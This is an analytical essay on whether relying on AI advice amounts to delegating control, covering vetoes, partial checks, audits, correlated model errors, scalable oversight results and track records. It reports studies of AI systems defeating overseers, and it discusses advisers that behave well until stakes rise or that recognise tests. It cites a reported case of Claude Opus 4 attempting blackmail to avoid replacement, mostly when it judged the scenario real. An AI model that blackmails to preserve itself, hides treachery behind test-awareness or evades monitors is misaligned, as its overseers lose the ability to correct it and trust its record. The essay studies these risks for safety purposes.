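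But the AI can credibly say whether the right budget is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). If it says "low", she picks the middle of the lower range, 0.15. If it says "high", she picks the middle of the upper range, 0.65. When the right budget is exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two messages. Below 0.3 it prefers that she choose 0.15, and above 0.3 it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

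She can't get more detail than this. For the AI to be honest, each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the difference in aims. Three ranges would need a total width of at least 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the whole scale.

Her average loss is then 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. If she ignored the AI and always chose 0.5, she would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. If she let the AI choose, every budget would be 0.1 too high and she would lose 0.1², or 0.01. Listening warily corrects the bias, since her budgets average 0.5, as they should, instead of the AI's 0.6. But her budgets are less accurate than the AI's, and in this example she loses more from that than she gains from correcting the bias.

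This is an exception to the equivalence claim. The minister acts on every message without checking any, yet the budgets differ from those the AI would have set as her delegate. She keeps control but makes worse decisions. The table gives her average loss for other differences in aims. The second column gives the largest number of ranges that the AI can credibly distinguish.

| Difference in aims | Ranges | Loss if she listens warily | Loss if she delegates |
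|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once the difference reaches 0.25, the AI can't tell her anything she should believe, but she still does better by delegating until it reaches about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. So a minister who insists on deciding for herself may keep her authority but leave the public worse off.

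Later work qualifies this. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that a go-between with the opposite bias can make a junior official's reports more informative by filtering them, and that advice then works better than delegation for some differences in aims. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what suits him best. If he has to persuade someone else, he knows that person will discount advice based on such information, which can lead him to learn things equally useful to both. An AI adviser often chooses what to look up, so people may sometimes get better research from it by keeping the decision themselves.

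The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model knows exactly how far the AI's aims differ from hers, and in which direction. A company that buys a commercial AI model probably doesn't know this about its AI, as Park observed. If the minister wrongly assumed that the AI shared her aims, she would accept each inflated figure and end up with the same budgets as if she had delegated the decisions to the AI.

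A fixed habit of discounting doesn't help much either if the AI can predict it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who averages an adviser's figure with her own first guess. Suppose her guess is 40, she gives both figures equal weight, and the adviser's target for her answer is 60. The adviser recommends 80, and she settles on 60. She believes she has made up her own mind because her answer is 20 below the recommendation, but the adviser has hit its target. In the model, the adviser misses its target only if it can't tell whether she will also consult another AI. The minister avoids this problem because she asks what the AI would have reason to say in each situation, which takes more thought than averaging.

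Discounting also requires a decision that comes in degrees, such as how much a hospital should spend. It isn't possible when the choice is yes or no, such as whether to operate. Suppose a minister has to accept or reject projects whose value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the AI counts each one as 0.2 better than it is. It recommends every project above −0.2. Those projects are worth 0.4 to her on average, so she should accept them all, and those it rejects are worth −0.6 on average, so she should reject them all. Even if she knows the AI's bias, every decision will be the one the AI would have made as her delegate. Rejecting everything it recommends would make sense only if she thought the bias was at least 1, five times as large.

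### What happens after a refusal

People who can't judge a recommendation can still turn it down, and the prospect of refusal may lead an adviser to propose less. In 1978, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed a similar situation, in which a committee proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. How well the voters do depends heavily on what happens if they reject it.

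Suppose an AI proposes changes to a city's bus service, where 0 is today's service and 1 is a huge expansion. The council would like 0.4, and the AI aims for 1. If the council refuses, the service stays at 0, which is 0.4 away from what the council wants. The council will therefore accept anything up to 0.8, which is just as far away. The AI proposes 0.8 and the council agrees. The council has kept the service below 1, but it is no better off than if it had refused.

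Now suppose the council's own planners have left because the AI did their work so well. Nobody else can keep the timetable running, so refusing the AI's proposal would make the service worse than today's, at −0.6. That is one point away from the council's preferred 0.4, so the council will accept anything up to 1.4. The AI proposes 1 and gets it, just as it would if the council had delegated the decision.

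| Service after a refusal | Highest proposal the council accepts | What the AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The council has the same legal right to refuse in every row. In the top row, most of its power comes from still having planners who can improve the service to 0.3 without the AI. A city could move from the top of the table to the bottom over ten years without anybody voting to give the AI more authority. Something similar may be starting with the doctors in Poland who found fewer growths without AI after working with it, since a doctor who has lost the skill gives up more by switching the AI off.

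The veto is also stronger in the model than it would be against advice that people can't check, because the council in the model can see how large each proposal is. If it couldn't tell 0.5 from 0.8, it could only accept or refuse the AI's proposals as a group, and it would do best to accept them all if they were better on average than the outcome of a refusal. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of aims is extreme. An agent who fears refusal shapes his proposals so that she will accept them, and the decision then reflects less of what he knows.

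Dismissing an adviser means refusing all its future advice, so it also depends on what would replace the adviser. A council that drops one AI may find that every rival product runs on the same model. The threat of dismissal gives a human adviser a reason to behave better because he wants to keep his job. It gives no such reason to an AI that doesn't care whether it stays in use, and an AI that does care creates other dangers.

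An AI may make itself harder to dismiss even if it has no wish to stay. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, that most plans will work better if the AI that devised them also oversees them. A tool that ranks plans by how well they would work will therefore favour those that bring people back to it for more advice. If the council asks for the best bus network, it may get one that needs hourly adjustments only the AI can calculate, which would make the council's veto much weaker the following year.

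Choosing the questions can protect people better than a veto does. A doctor who asks which of two antibiotics is more likely to work, and always takes the answer on trust, lets the AI choose only between treatments she already thought reasonable. But twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one option out of 2²⁰, or about a million, so someone who follows all twenty may end up somewhere she never considered. The protection disappears if she asks what she ought to do, or lets the AI suggest the next question. Yudkowsky wondered in 2008 why an oracle would need human questioners if it knew what they should ask.

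### How close advice comes to delegation

A hospital that uses an AI to recommend which patients to send home could give it almost any amount of control. If the doctors can only tick "yes" or "no", they always tick "yes", and nobody there could draw up the list without the AI, then the equivalence claim holds exactly. The same patients go home on the same days as they would if the hospital had given the AI the right to discharge them.

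The claim is roughly true if the doctors refuse only the recommendations that look outrageous, because the AI then decides everything else. An AI that can predict the doctors' reactions will stay just short of what they would refuse, so they may go for months without refusing anything and conclude that the AI agrees with them.

The claim fails if the doctors ask the AI only whether a patient's fever will return, then weigh the answer against her wishes and the state of her home when deciding whether to discharge her. Even if they believe every forecast without checking it, the AI controls far less than it would if it had the right to discharge patients. The claim also fails if the doctors correct for a bias they understand, as the minister does with her flood budget.

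A hospital could instead ask the AI for each patient's risk of readmission and send home everyone below 5%. The claim is then true, because the same patients go home whether a doctor or a computer applies the rule, but the AI has little power in either case. The people who chose the 5% cutoff have the power, provided that the forecasts don't change the risks they describe.

Delegating decisions to an AI still differs from following its advice in ways that don't show up in any single decision. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day would need about 83 hours of staff time to spend 30 seconds on each. One clerk working an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds per claim. If the insurer lets the AI decide, it needs no clerk and can take on ten times as many claims the same day. Rubber-stamped advice can produce the same result as delegation on each claim while the insurer is small, but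 needing a signature on every claim limits how fast the insurer can grow.

An AI that only gives advice is also easier to stop. If the clerk goes on strike, payments stop, but if the insurer has delegated the decisions to the AI, they continue until somebody intervenes, and that person needs to know which accounts and passwords the AI is using. People who carry out a plan themselves also see how it unfolds. Armstrong gives the example of a plan that starts by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first two deaths, however well the tool had disguised the plan.

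Armstrong didn't find this very reassuring. If a tool looks for plans that will succeed even though people can stop them halfway, it will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A commenter replied that a tool need not search in this way. If someone asks which bridge design would be sturdiest once built, the tool can answer without considering how to get its design accepted. The risk therefore depends largely on whether the AI takes people's reactions into account when it ranks its plans. It also depends on whether the plan can be stopped partway, as when a council cancels a new bus network after a bad first month. A president who orders a missile strike on an AI's recommendation has no such chance once the missile has hit.

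## How much control partial checks take back

A city council can limit an AI's control over a new bus network even if no councillor fully understands the AI's plan. The councillors can add up the cost, confirm that every district keeps a service, and refuse any timetable that would have drivers working illegal hours. They can't tell whether the plan is the best one available or how it will affect traffic in ten years. But their checks restrict the AI to tolerable plans, which leaves it with much less power than if it could choose any plan.

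This reply to the argument is attractive because people would have to do so little. They usually check some of an AI's advice, and they don't need to understand its reasoning to recognise the outcomes they fear most. If they can reject the worst plans, they may remove most of the danger, even if the AI decides everything else.

### A check as a filter

A partial check divides plans into those that pass and those that fail. The reviewers can't tell the passing plans apart, so the AI in effect still decides which of them to adopt, but its control is limited to that choice.

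Suppose the AI has 1,000 possible plans. Each plan's value to the AI is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is independent of the others. The best of *n* such plans is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so with no check the AI gets about 0.999. If the council rejects 900 plans with a test unrelated to the AI's aims, such as a page limit, the best of the remaining 100 is still worth about 0.990 to the AI. Even if only ten plans pass, the best is worth about 0.909, so rejecting 99% of the plans reduces what the AI gets by less than a tenth.

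Suppose the test instead removes exactly the plans that would harm the city, and there are 900 of these. An AI that doesn't care about the harm either way can still choose freely among the other 100 and still gets about 0.990, but the city is safe whichever it picks. With the page limit, its choice would have had a 90% chance of being harmful.

If the AI's aims are opposed to the city's, the right test also takes away nearly all of its control. Suppose the AI values plans by how much harm they do, so it prefers all 900 harmful plans to the other 100. A perfect test then leaves it with those 100, and the best of them is worth only about 0.100 to it.

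Real tests let some harmful plans through. The table shows what happens if the test misses harmful plans at random and this hostile AI can predict which ones will pass.

| Share of harmful plans the test catches | Value to the AI of its best passing plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.990 |
| 99% | 0.900 |
| 99.9% | 0.41 |
| All | 0.100 |

A test that catches 90% of harmful plans is no better here than the page limit, because about 90 harmful plans still pass and the AI needs only one of them.

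Which plans the test catches matters more than how many. A test that catches the 500 most harmful plans and misses the other 400 has a success rate of only 56%, but it leaves the AI with about 0.500, which is much better for the city than catching 99% at random. A crude test for disasters can therefore protect people better than a sophisticated test with a much higher success rate, which is a strong argument for partial checks.

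### Testing the parts and trying the whole

People often test the parts of a plan that are easy to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks using an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code or run their own examples. They fixed 28 of these defects and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

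Participants readily noticed defects that made the supplied tests fail, so the tests worked well for the defects they covered. Participants who found a hidden defect had spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed one. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

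Checking only some parts of an answer can miss an error that makes the whole answer wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade every step of 200 solutions that leading AI models wrote for competition mathematics problems. More than half of the steps by one model, Claude Sonnet 4, were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The solutions averaged about nine steps. If a nine-step solution has one wrong step, a reviewer who checks three steps at random will find the mistake only a third of the time.

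Sometimes every part of a body of work is sound and the overall conclusion is still wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that produces ten research papers, each giving evidence that its successor is safe and each with a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if the papers are independent, but 20% if they all rest on the same assumption and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false. A reviewer could correctly approve every paper and still be far too confident that the successor is safe.

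A small trial avoids this problem because it tests the whole plan at once. A hospital that gives a new treatment to 300 patients can discover a dangerous interaction between two drugs without knowing why it happens. But a side effect that kills one patient in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of that size, and one that takes ten years to develop won't appear. A small trial can also miss harms that come from scale. A navigation app may save time for a few drivers by sending them down a quiet side street, then cause a traffic jam when it sends everyone the same way.

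A trial is also misleading if the AI can tell that it is a trial and behaves differently. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen by accident. An AI asked to test another AI for hidden aims might save the test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the second AI. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

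### Audits and short lists

An insurer whose AI recommends decisions on 10,000 claims a day can't read them all, but one clerk could pick 20 at random and spend 24 minutes on each. If 1% of the recommendations are bad, she has an 18% chance of finding at least one each day and a 98% chance over 20 working days. By then the insurer will have acted on about 2,000 bad recommendations. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a pattern of small mistakes while there is still time to correct it, but they will rarely stop a single disastrous mistake, because the clerk has only a one in 500 chance of picking that claim. The insurer can fix part of this problem by auditing every very large claim.

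Audits work only if a careful reviewer can recognise a bad recommendation, so they help when people lack time but not when they couldn't judge the recommendation however long they had. Yudkowsky warns, as do Bowkis and colleagues, that if developers also use the results to train the AI, it may learn to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. If the clerk then finds fewer bad recommendations each month, the AI may have improved, or its mistakes may have become harder to see.

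People can instead check the options before they ask for advice, and restrict the AI to a short list. A hospital might let an AI recommend only drugs from a list of ten that its pharmacists consider safe for a given condition, however persuasive the AI's reasons for recommending another. In the filter model, ten options still leave the AI with about 0.909, so it keeps nearly all of its freedom to pursue its own aims, but only by recommending drugs that the pharmacists have already accepted.

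The list also has a drawback if the AI is trustworthy. If the AI's goals exactly match the patients', the fall from 0.999 to 0.909 is a loss for the patients too, because the best treatment may not be on the list. The pharmacists could ask the AI to suggest additions, but then the AI would be helping to write the list, which Park identifies as a source of real authority.

A short list can also hide a bias that shows up only across many decisions. Park had language models rank the groups affected by business decisions, and found that the vendor's training changed whose interests the models put first. Suppose a company's AI chooses between two acceptable options 200 times a year and favours customers over employees every time. Each choice passes the company's check, but the company ends up with a policy of favouring customers that nobody there adopted.

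### Several advisers with the same blind spots

Asking several AIs the same question is an easy check on any of them, but how much it helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If each of three advisers independently missed one fatal flaw in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. If they tended to miss the same flaws, all three would miss more than that.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Someone who treats disagreement between two models as a warning would get that warning in only 40% of the cases where both are wrong, instead of the 67% expected with random errors. More accurate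 models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a person who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may get less independent advice.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were forecasting the same yes-or-no events. Any forecast between 0% and 100% is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so even forecasters who reasoned separately would have correlated errors by this measure.

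Taking a vote can be worse than asking one good adviser. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who can recognise a good answer would gain much more from the group than a person who can only count votes. The weak chess player who beat a stronger computer did something similar when he judged his advisers' suggestions for himself.

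Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either. Pandit and colleagues had a small model judge the steps of the mathematical solutions up to 16 times and took a majority vote, but this did not meaningfully improve on a single judgement. The model's accuracy improved considerably when it reasoned for longer before making a single judgement.

A different adviser can still be useful as a critic. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on a test of general knowledge, a model from another family exposed a model's errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger checker did better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a weaker AI judge a stronger model's answer to a programming or logic problem, along with another AI's critique of it. In three of five pairings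 of models, the critique helped, lowering the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to take the critic's word instead of checking the critique.

### How often weaker judges catch stronger systems

All of these checks depend on the reviewer recognising a mistake when they see one. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to check answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using other AIs. They were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done just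 as well by accepting every answer without checking it.

The research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many treated an answer as confirmed when they found nothing that contradicted it. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer, but these didn't help. The four subjects were hard for outsiders, and experts might have done much better.

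Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone, apparently because they questioned it well. But on the general-knowledge questions, longer conversations with the AI were associated with more wrong answers. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy can outperform both people and AI working alone, but it corrects only the AI's mistakes on questions the person could already answer. A better AI makes fewer of those mistakes.

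Experts notice many errors in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right or wrong, so the errors they missed probably had limited influence on them.

Researchers can study larger gaps in ability by having weaker AIs judge stronger ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both writers and checkers of answers. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, even though nobody had asked the stronger model to deceive. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models carried an early mistake through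 an otherwise consistent argument.

These results also suggest that people can keep more control by choosing an adviser whose mistakes are easy to catch. On one set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the version with 9 billion. After another model filtered out the answers it classified as wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points. People who can check the answers they receive may therefore lose little by using a weaker adviser.

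Pandit and colleagues found a similar weakness in weaker models, which approved nearly every step of the mathematical solutions, including most of the wrong ones. Three leading models got a larger share of steps right when checking them than when writing them, which the researchers took as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than producing. The evidence is modest, because a checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps the writer got right, and so would get the same score.

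None of these models were trying to get a wrong answer past the checker. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied models that do try to defeat oversight, using four games in which an overseer model tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They estimated how often the overseer would win if its opponent were 400 points stronger on a public ranking of general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which the overseer vets a slightly stronger model that then vets a still stronger one.

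| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is hardly better than a coin toss. However, all four estimates come from trend lines fitted to the results of early 2025 models that had been told to play a role. In the backdoor games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers beat the weakest reviewers only about half the time.

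The trend lines also suggest that AI progress needn't make oversight harder if overseers improve too. Greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in Mafia, debate and the wargames, but helped the attacker more in the backdoor game. People who rely on unaided judgement don't get this benefit, because their ability stays the same while their advisers improve.

### What a partial check leaves to the adviser

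The programmers who used the coding agent fixed 39% of the hidden defects. If 10% of an adviser's programs contained unintentional defects, reviewers this good would reduce the share to about 6%, which is a useful improvement. But the average is a poor guide to how well reviewers would do against an adviser that chooses where to put its defects. Participants caught 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% in another task, and an AI trying to get a defect past reviewers would put it in the second.

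Control is still a matter of degree, so the equivalence claim is too simple if it treats every adviser whose reasoning people can't follow as a delegate. If a council reliably rejects ruinous bus plans, the AI no longer has the power to ruin the city with one, even if the council never understands the plan it adopts. How much more control the council has taken back depends on whether its test measures what it cares about and whether the AI can find plans that pass without being good.

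The same tests can limit an AI that acts directly. The insurer could let its AI pay claims and have a program block any payment above a fixed sum. The program would work as well as a clerk who refused every claim above that sum. A partial check that people can write down as a rule therefore protects them equally whether the AI advises them or acts for them. Keeping a person in the decision adds protection only if she would notice something that nobody thought to put in the rules.

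## Trust earned by a track record

The second reply to the argument about authority is that an AI adviser can earn trust through its track record, as pilots and surgeons do. Airline passengers can't judge how a pilot handles a crosswind, and most patients can't judge a surgeon's plan for an operation, but they are usually right to trust the expert because results show who is reliable. Similarly, someone who follows an AI adviser because its last 5,000 recommendations turned out well has a reason to follow the next one, even if she can't assess it.

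This reply is consistent with the equivalence claim. A passenger who trusts a pilot's record still has no control over the landing, and can only choose whether to fly with that airline again. If the reply succeeds, it shows that people can have good reasons for letting an adviser decide.

### How a layperson can judge an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert herself. She can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, look at their credentials, consider what each stands to gain, and find out how often each has been right. Goldman thought the track record might be the best evidence.

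Scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing the right ones, and a layperson doesn't know them. Goldman's solution is that a statement she can't check at one time may be obvious to her at another. In his example, only someone with special training can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can infer that this person has special knowledge, without learning what it is.

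Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success when each question has many possible answers. One person in 32 will call five coin tosses correctly by chance, but a doctor who repeatedly picks one that works from tens of thousands of medicines almost certainly isn't guessing. Goldman added that the treated patients should recover faster than untreated ones. Without that comparison, a doctor could earn a good reputation by treating colds, which go away whatever she prescribes.

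Goldman didn't claim that laypeople can always do this. A juror who hears two expert witnesses can't look up their records. Records can also mislead people who don't know the field, since a surgeon who takes the sickest patients may have more patients die than a worse surgeon who turns them away. An AI's record is easier to obtain, because a company can run the AI on thousands of old cases in an afternoon. But the outcomes of old cases, unlike the eclipse, may have been in the AI's training data, in which case the AI could repeat them without being able to predict anything.

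### Forecasting hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is probably the best case for trusting an AI on its record. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the storm's position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it compares each forecast with what the storm did. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, when the center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific. The Atlantic forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days.

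Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the centre also scores a crude model that uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. It defines the skill of a forecast, as a percentage, as

100 × (crude model's error − forecast's error) / crude model's error.

The official Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead were off by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than the crude model's, which was about 190 nautical miles.

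Google DeepMind's AI model entered this contest in 2025. That season, its forecasts of storms' positions were slightly more accurate than the official ones up to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and more accurate from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through 6 September 2026 its position forecasts were again better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, but its wind speed forecasts were only about as good. A paper DeepMind published in Nature in August, described in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

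The model's most conspicuous success came in October with Hurricane Isaias. Conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, three days before the storm struck, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location, Destin, Florida. The leading physics-based systems predicted landfall at least a day late. However, Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) notes that DeepMind's model predicted Isaias's strength less accurately than the centre's own blend of models.

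Forecasters use the model without understanding why it is right. "It makes us a little uncomfortable," the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros. The centre tested AI models before using any for real decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. In 2026, eNCA reports, it added DeepMind's model to some of the averages it takes across several models. Its specialists still decide which models suit a particular storm and look at live data from aircraft and satellites.

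The specialists also keep the forecast steady. A model may move a storm's predicted path a long way in six hours and then move it back, which is little help to an official deciding whether to evacuate a coast. During Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller position errors than its rivals, but its forecasts at first jumped around. Lowry explains that the specialists adjust their forecasts gradually and knowingly give up some accuracy to do so. They trust the model because of its record but don't simply repeat it, even though repeating it would have given more accurate positions for much of 2026.

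### Why this record is informative

The model has made hundreds of similar forecasts, but they count as fewer independent tests, because two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. The number of storms therefore matters too. The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The eastern Pacific had 20, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). Thirty storms are enough to show that a model is good on average, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a kind of storm that comes once in 20 years.

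People can also check a five-day forecast within a week, and the centre publishes its forecasters' scores next to the models'. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett said that the official forecast beats any single model over many storms. Anyone can compare this claim with the centre's verification report, in which DeepMind's model had smaller position errors than the official forecast at several lead times in 2025.

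Outsiders can compare forecasting models themselves. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) found that DeepMind's FGN model gave better probabilities for a storm's location than Europe's main physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. It also found failures specific to each AI model. In August 2026, DeepMind announced in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* that it was making its model open source, which should make such comparisons easier.

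Google gains when its hurricane model is right, wherever the storm hits, and forecasters want the model to be right too. Records deserve less trust when somebody profits from a particular answer. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hurricane forecast also can't cause what it predicts, as a forecast of a bank run can, because the storm doesn't respond to it.

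### What 10,000 successes can prove

An AI adviser that has handled 10,000 cases without a failure could still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in each case independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. The table gives the same limit for other clean records. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit for all but the shortest records.

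| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Whether a failure rate of 0.03% is low enough depends on the decision. Few people would mind a bad film recommendation once in 3,000 evenings, but a health service that made a million treatment decisions a year at that rate would get 300 of them wrong. To show that an adviser fails less than once in a million cases, its developers would need about three million cases without a failure.

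The calculation holds only for cases like those in the record. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted hurricanes' positions well in 2025. But Lowry reports that it vastly underestimated their strength, which made its strength predictions worse than an estimate from the averages of past storms. Anyone who trusted it on strength because of its record on position would have expected much weaker hurricanes than occurred. The centre introduced a correction for one version of the model in August 2026.

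An AI can also change while its reputation stays the same. According to Meszaros, developers update AI weather models every few months or even weeks, while traditional models are updated at most once a year. A record of 10,000 cases may belong to a version no longer in use. The frequent updates don't seem to have hurt hurricane forecasting so far, since all the current versions of DeepMind's model did about equally well on Isaias.

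### Advisers that are reliable until the stakes rise

More successes don't help at all against an adviser that behaves well only when little is at stake. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an adviser is always reliable and a 5% chance that it is reliable only in low-stakes cases. Either kind would get through 10,000 low-stakes cases without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that its reliability depends on the stakes is then

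(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05,

which is exactly what it was at the start. Goldman uses the same mathematics to show that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would have agreed whether or not it was true. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.

A clean record can even lower the chance that an adviser will get a high-stakes case right. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the adviser is always reliable, a 5% chance that it fails only when the stakes are high, and a 50% chance that it is careless and fails in 1% of all cases. Before anyone tests it, the chance that it gets a high-stakes case right is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 94.5%. After 10,000 low-stakes successes, carelessness is practically ruled out, so the chance that the adviser is always reliable rises to 90% and the chance that it fails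 when the stakes are high rises to 10%. The chance that it gets a high-stakes case right has therefore fallen to 90%.

An AI could behave like this without planning to betray anyone, because high-stakes cases are often unusual and an AI that learned mostly from ordinary ones may handle them badly. An AI that recognises a high-stakes case and deliberately behaves differently is more dangerous. One of the liars in the LessWrong chess games had planned this kind of betrayal.

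Developers can test an adviser by staging high-stakes cases. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the adviser is treacherous, and that a treacherous adviser would have a 50% chance of mistaking each test for a real case and giving itself away, independently of the other tests. If the adviser passes one test, the chance that it is treacherous falls to about 2.6%, and if it passes five, to about 0.2%. But if a treacherous adviser would recognise every test, the chance stays at 5% no matter how many the adviser passes.

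There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could try to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. The model attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model's average score on a test can therefore be a poor guide to what it does when it takes a situation to be real. The experiment doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the better behaviour, because the model's stated belief may not have determined its choice.

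Defenders of trust in AI advisers can answer that human experts raise the same doubt. A surgeon's spotless 30-year record can't rule out that she would harm a patient for enough money. But patients don't rely only on her record. If she betrayed a patient, her colleagues might notice, a medical board could end her career and a court could send her to prison. Pilots have an even simpler reason to land safely, because a crash could kill them too.

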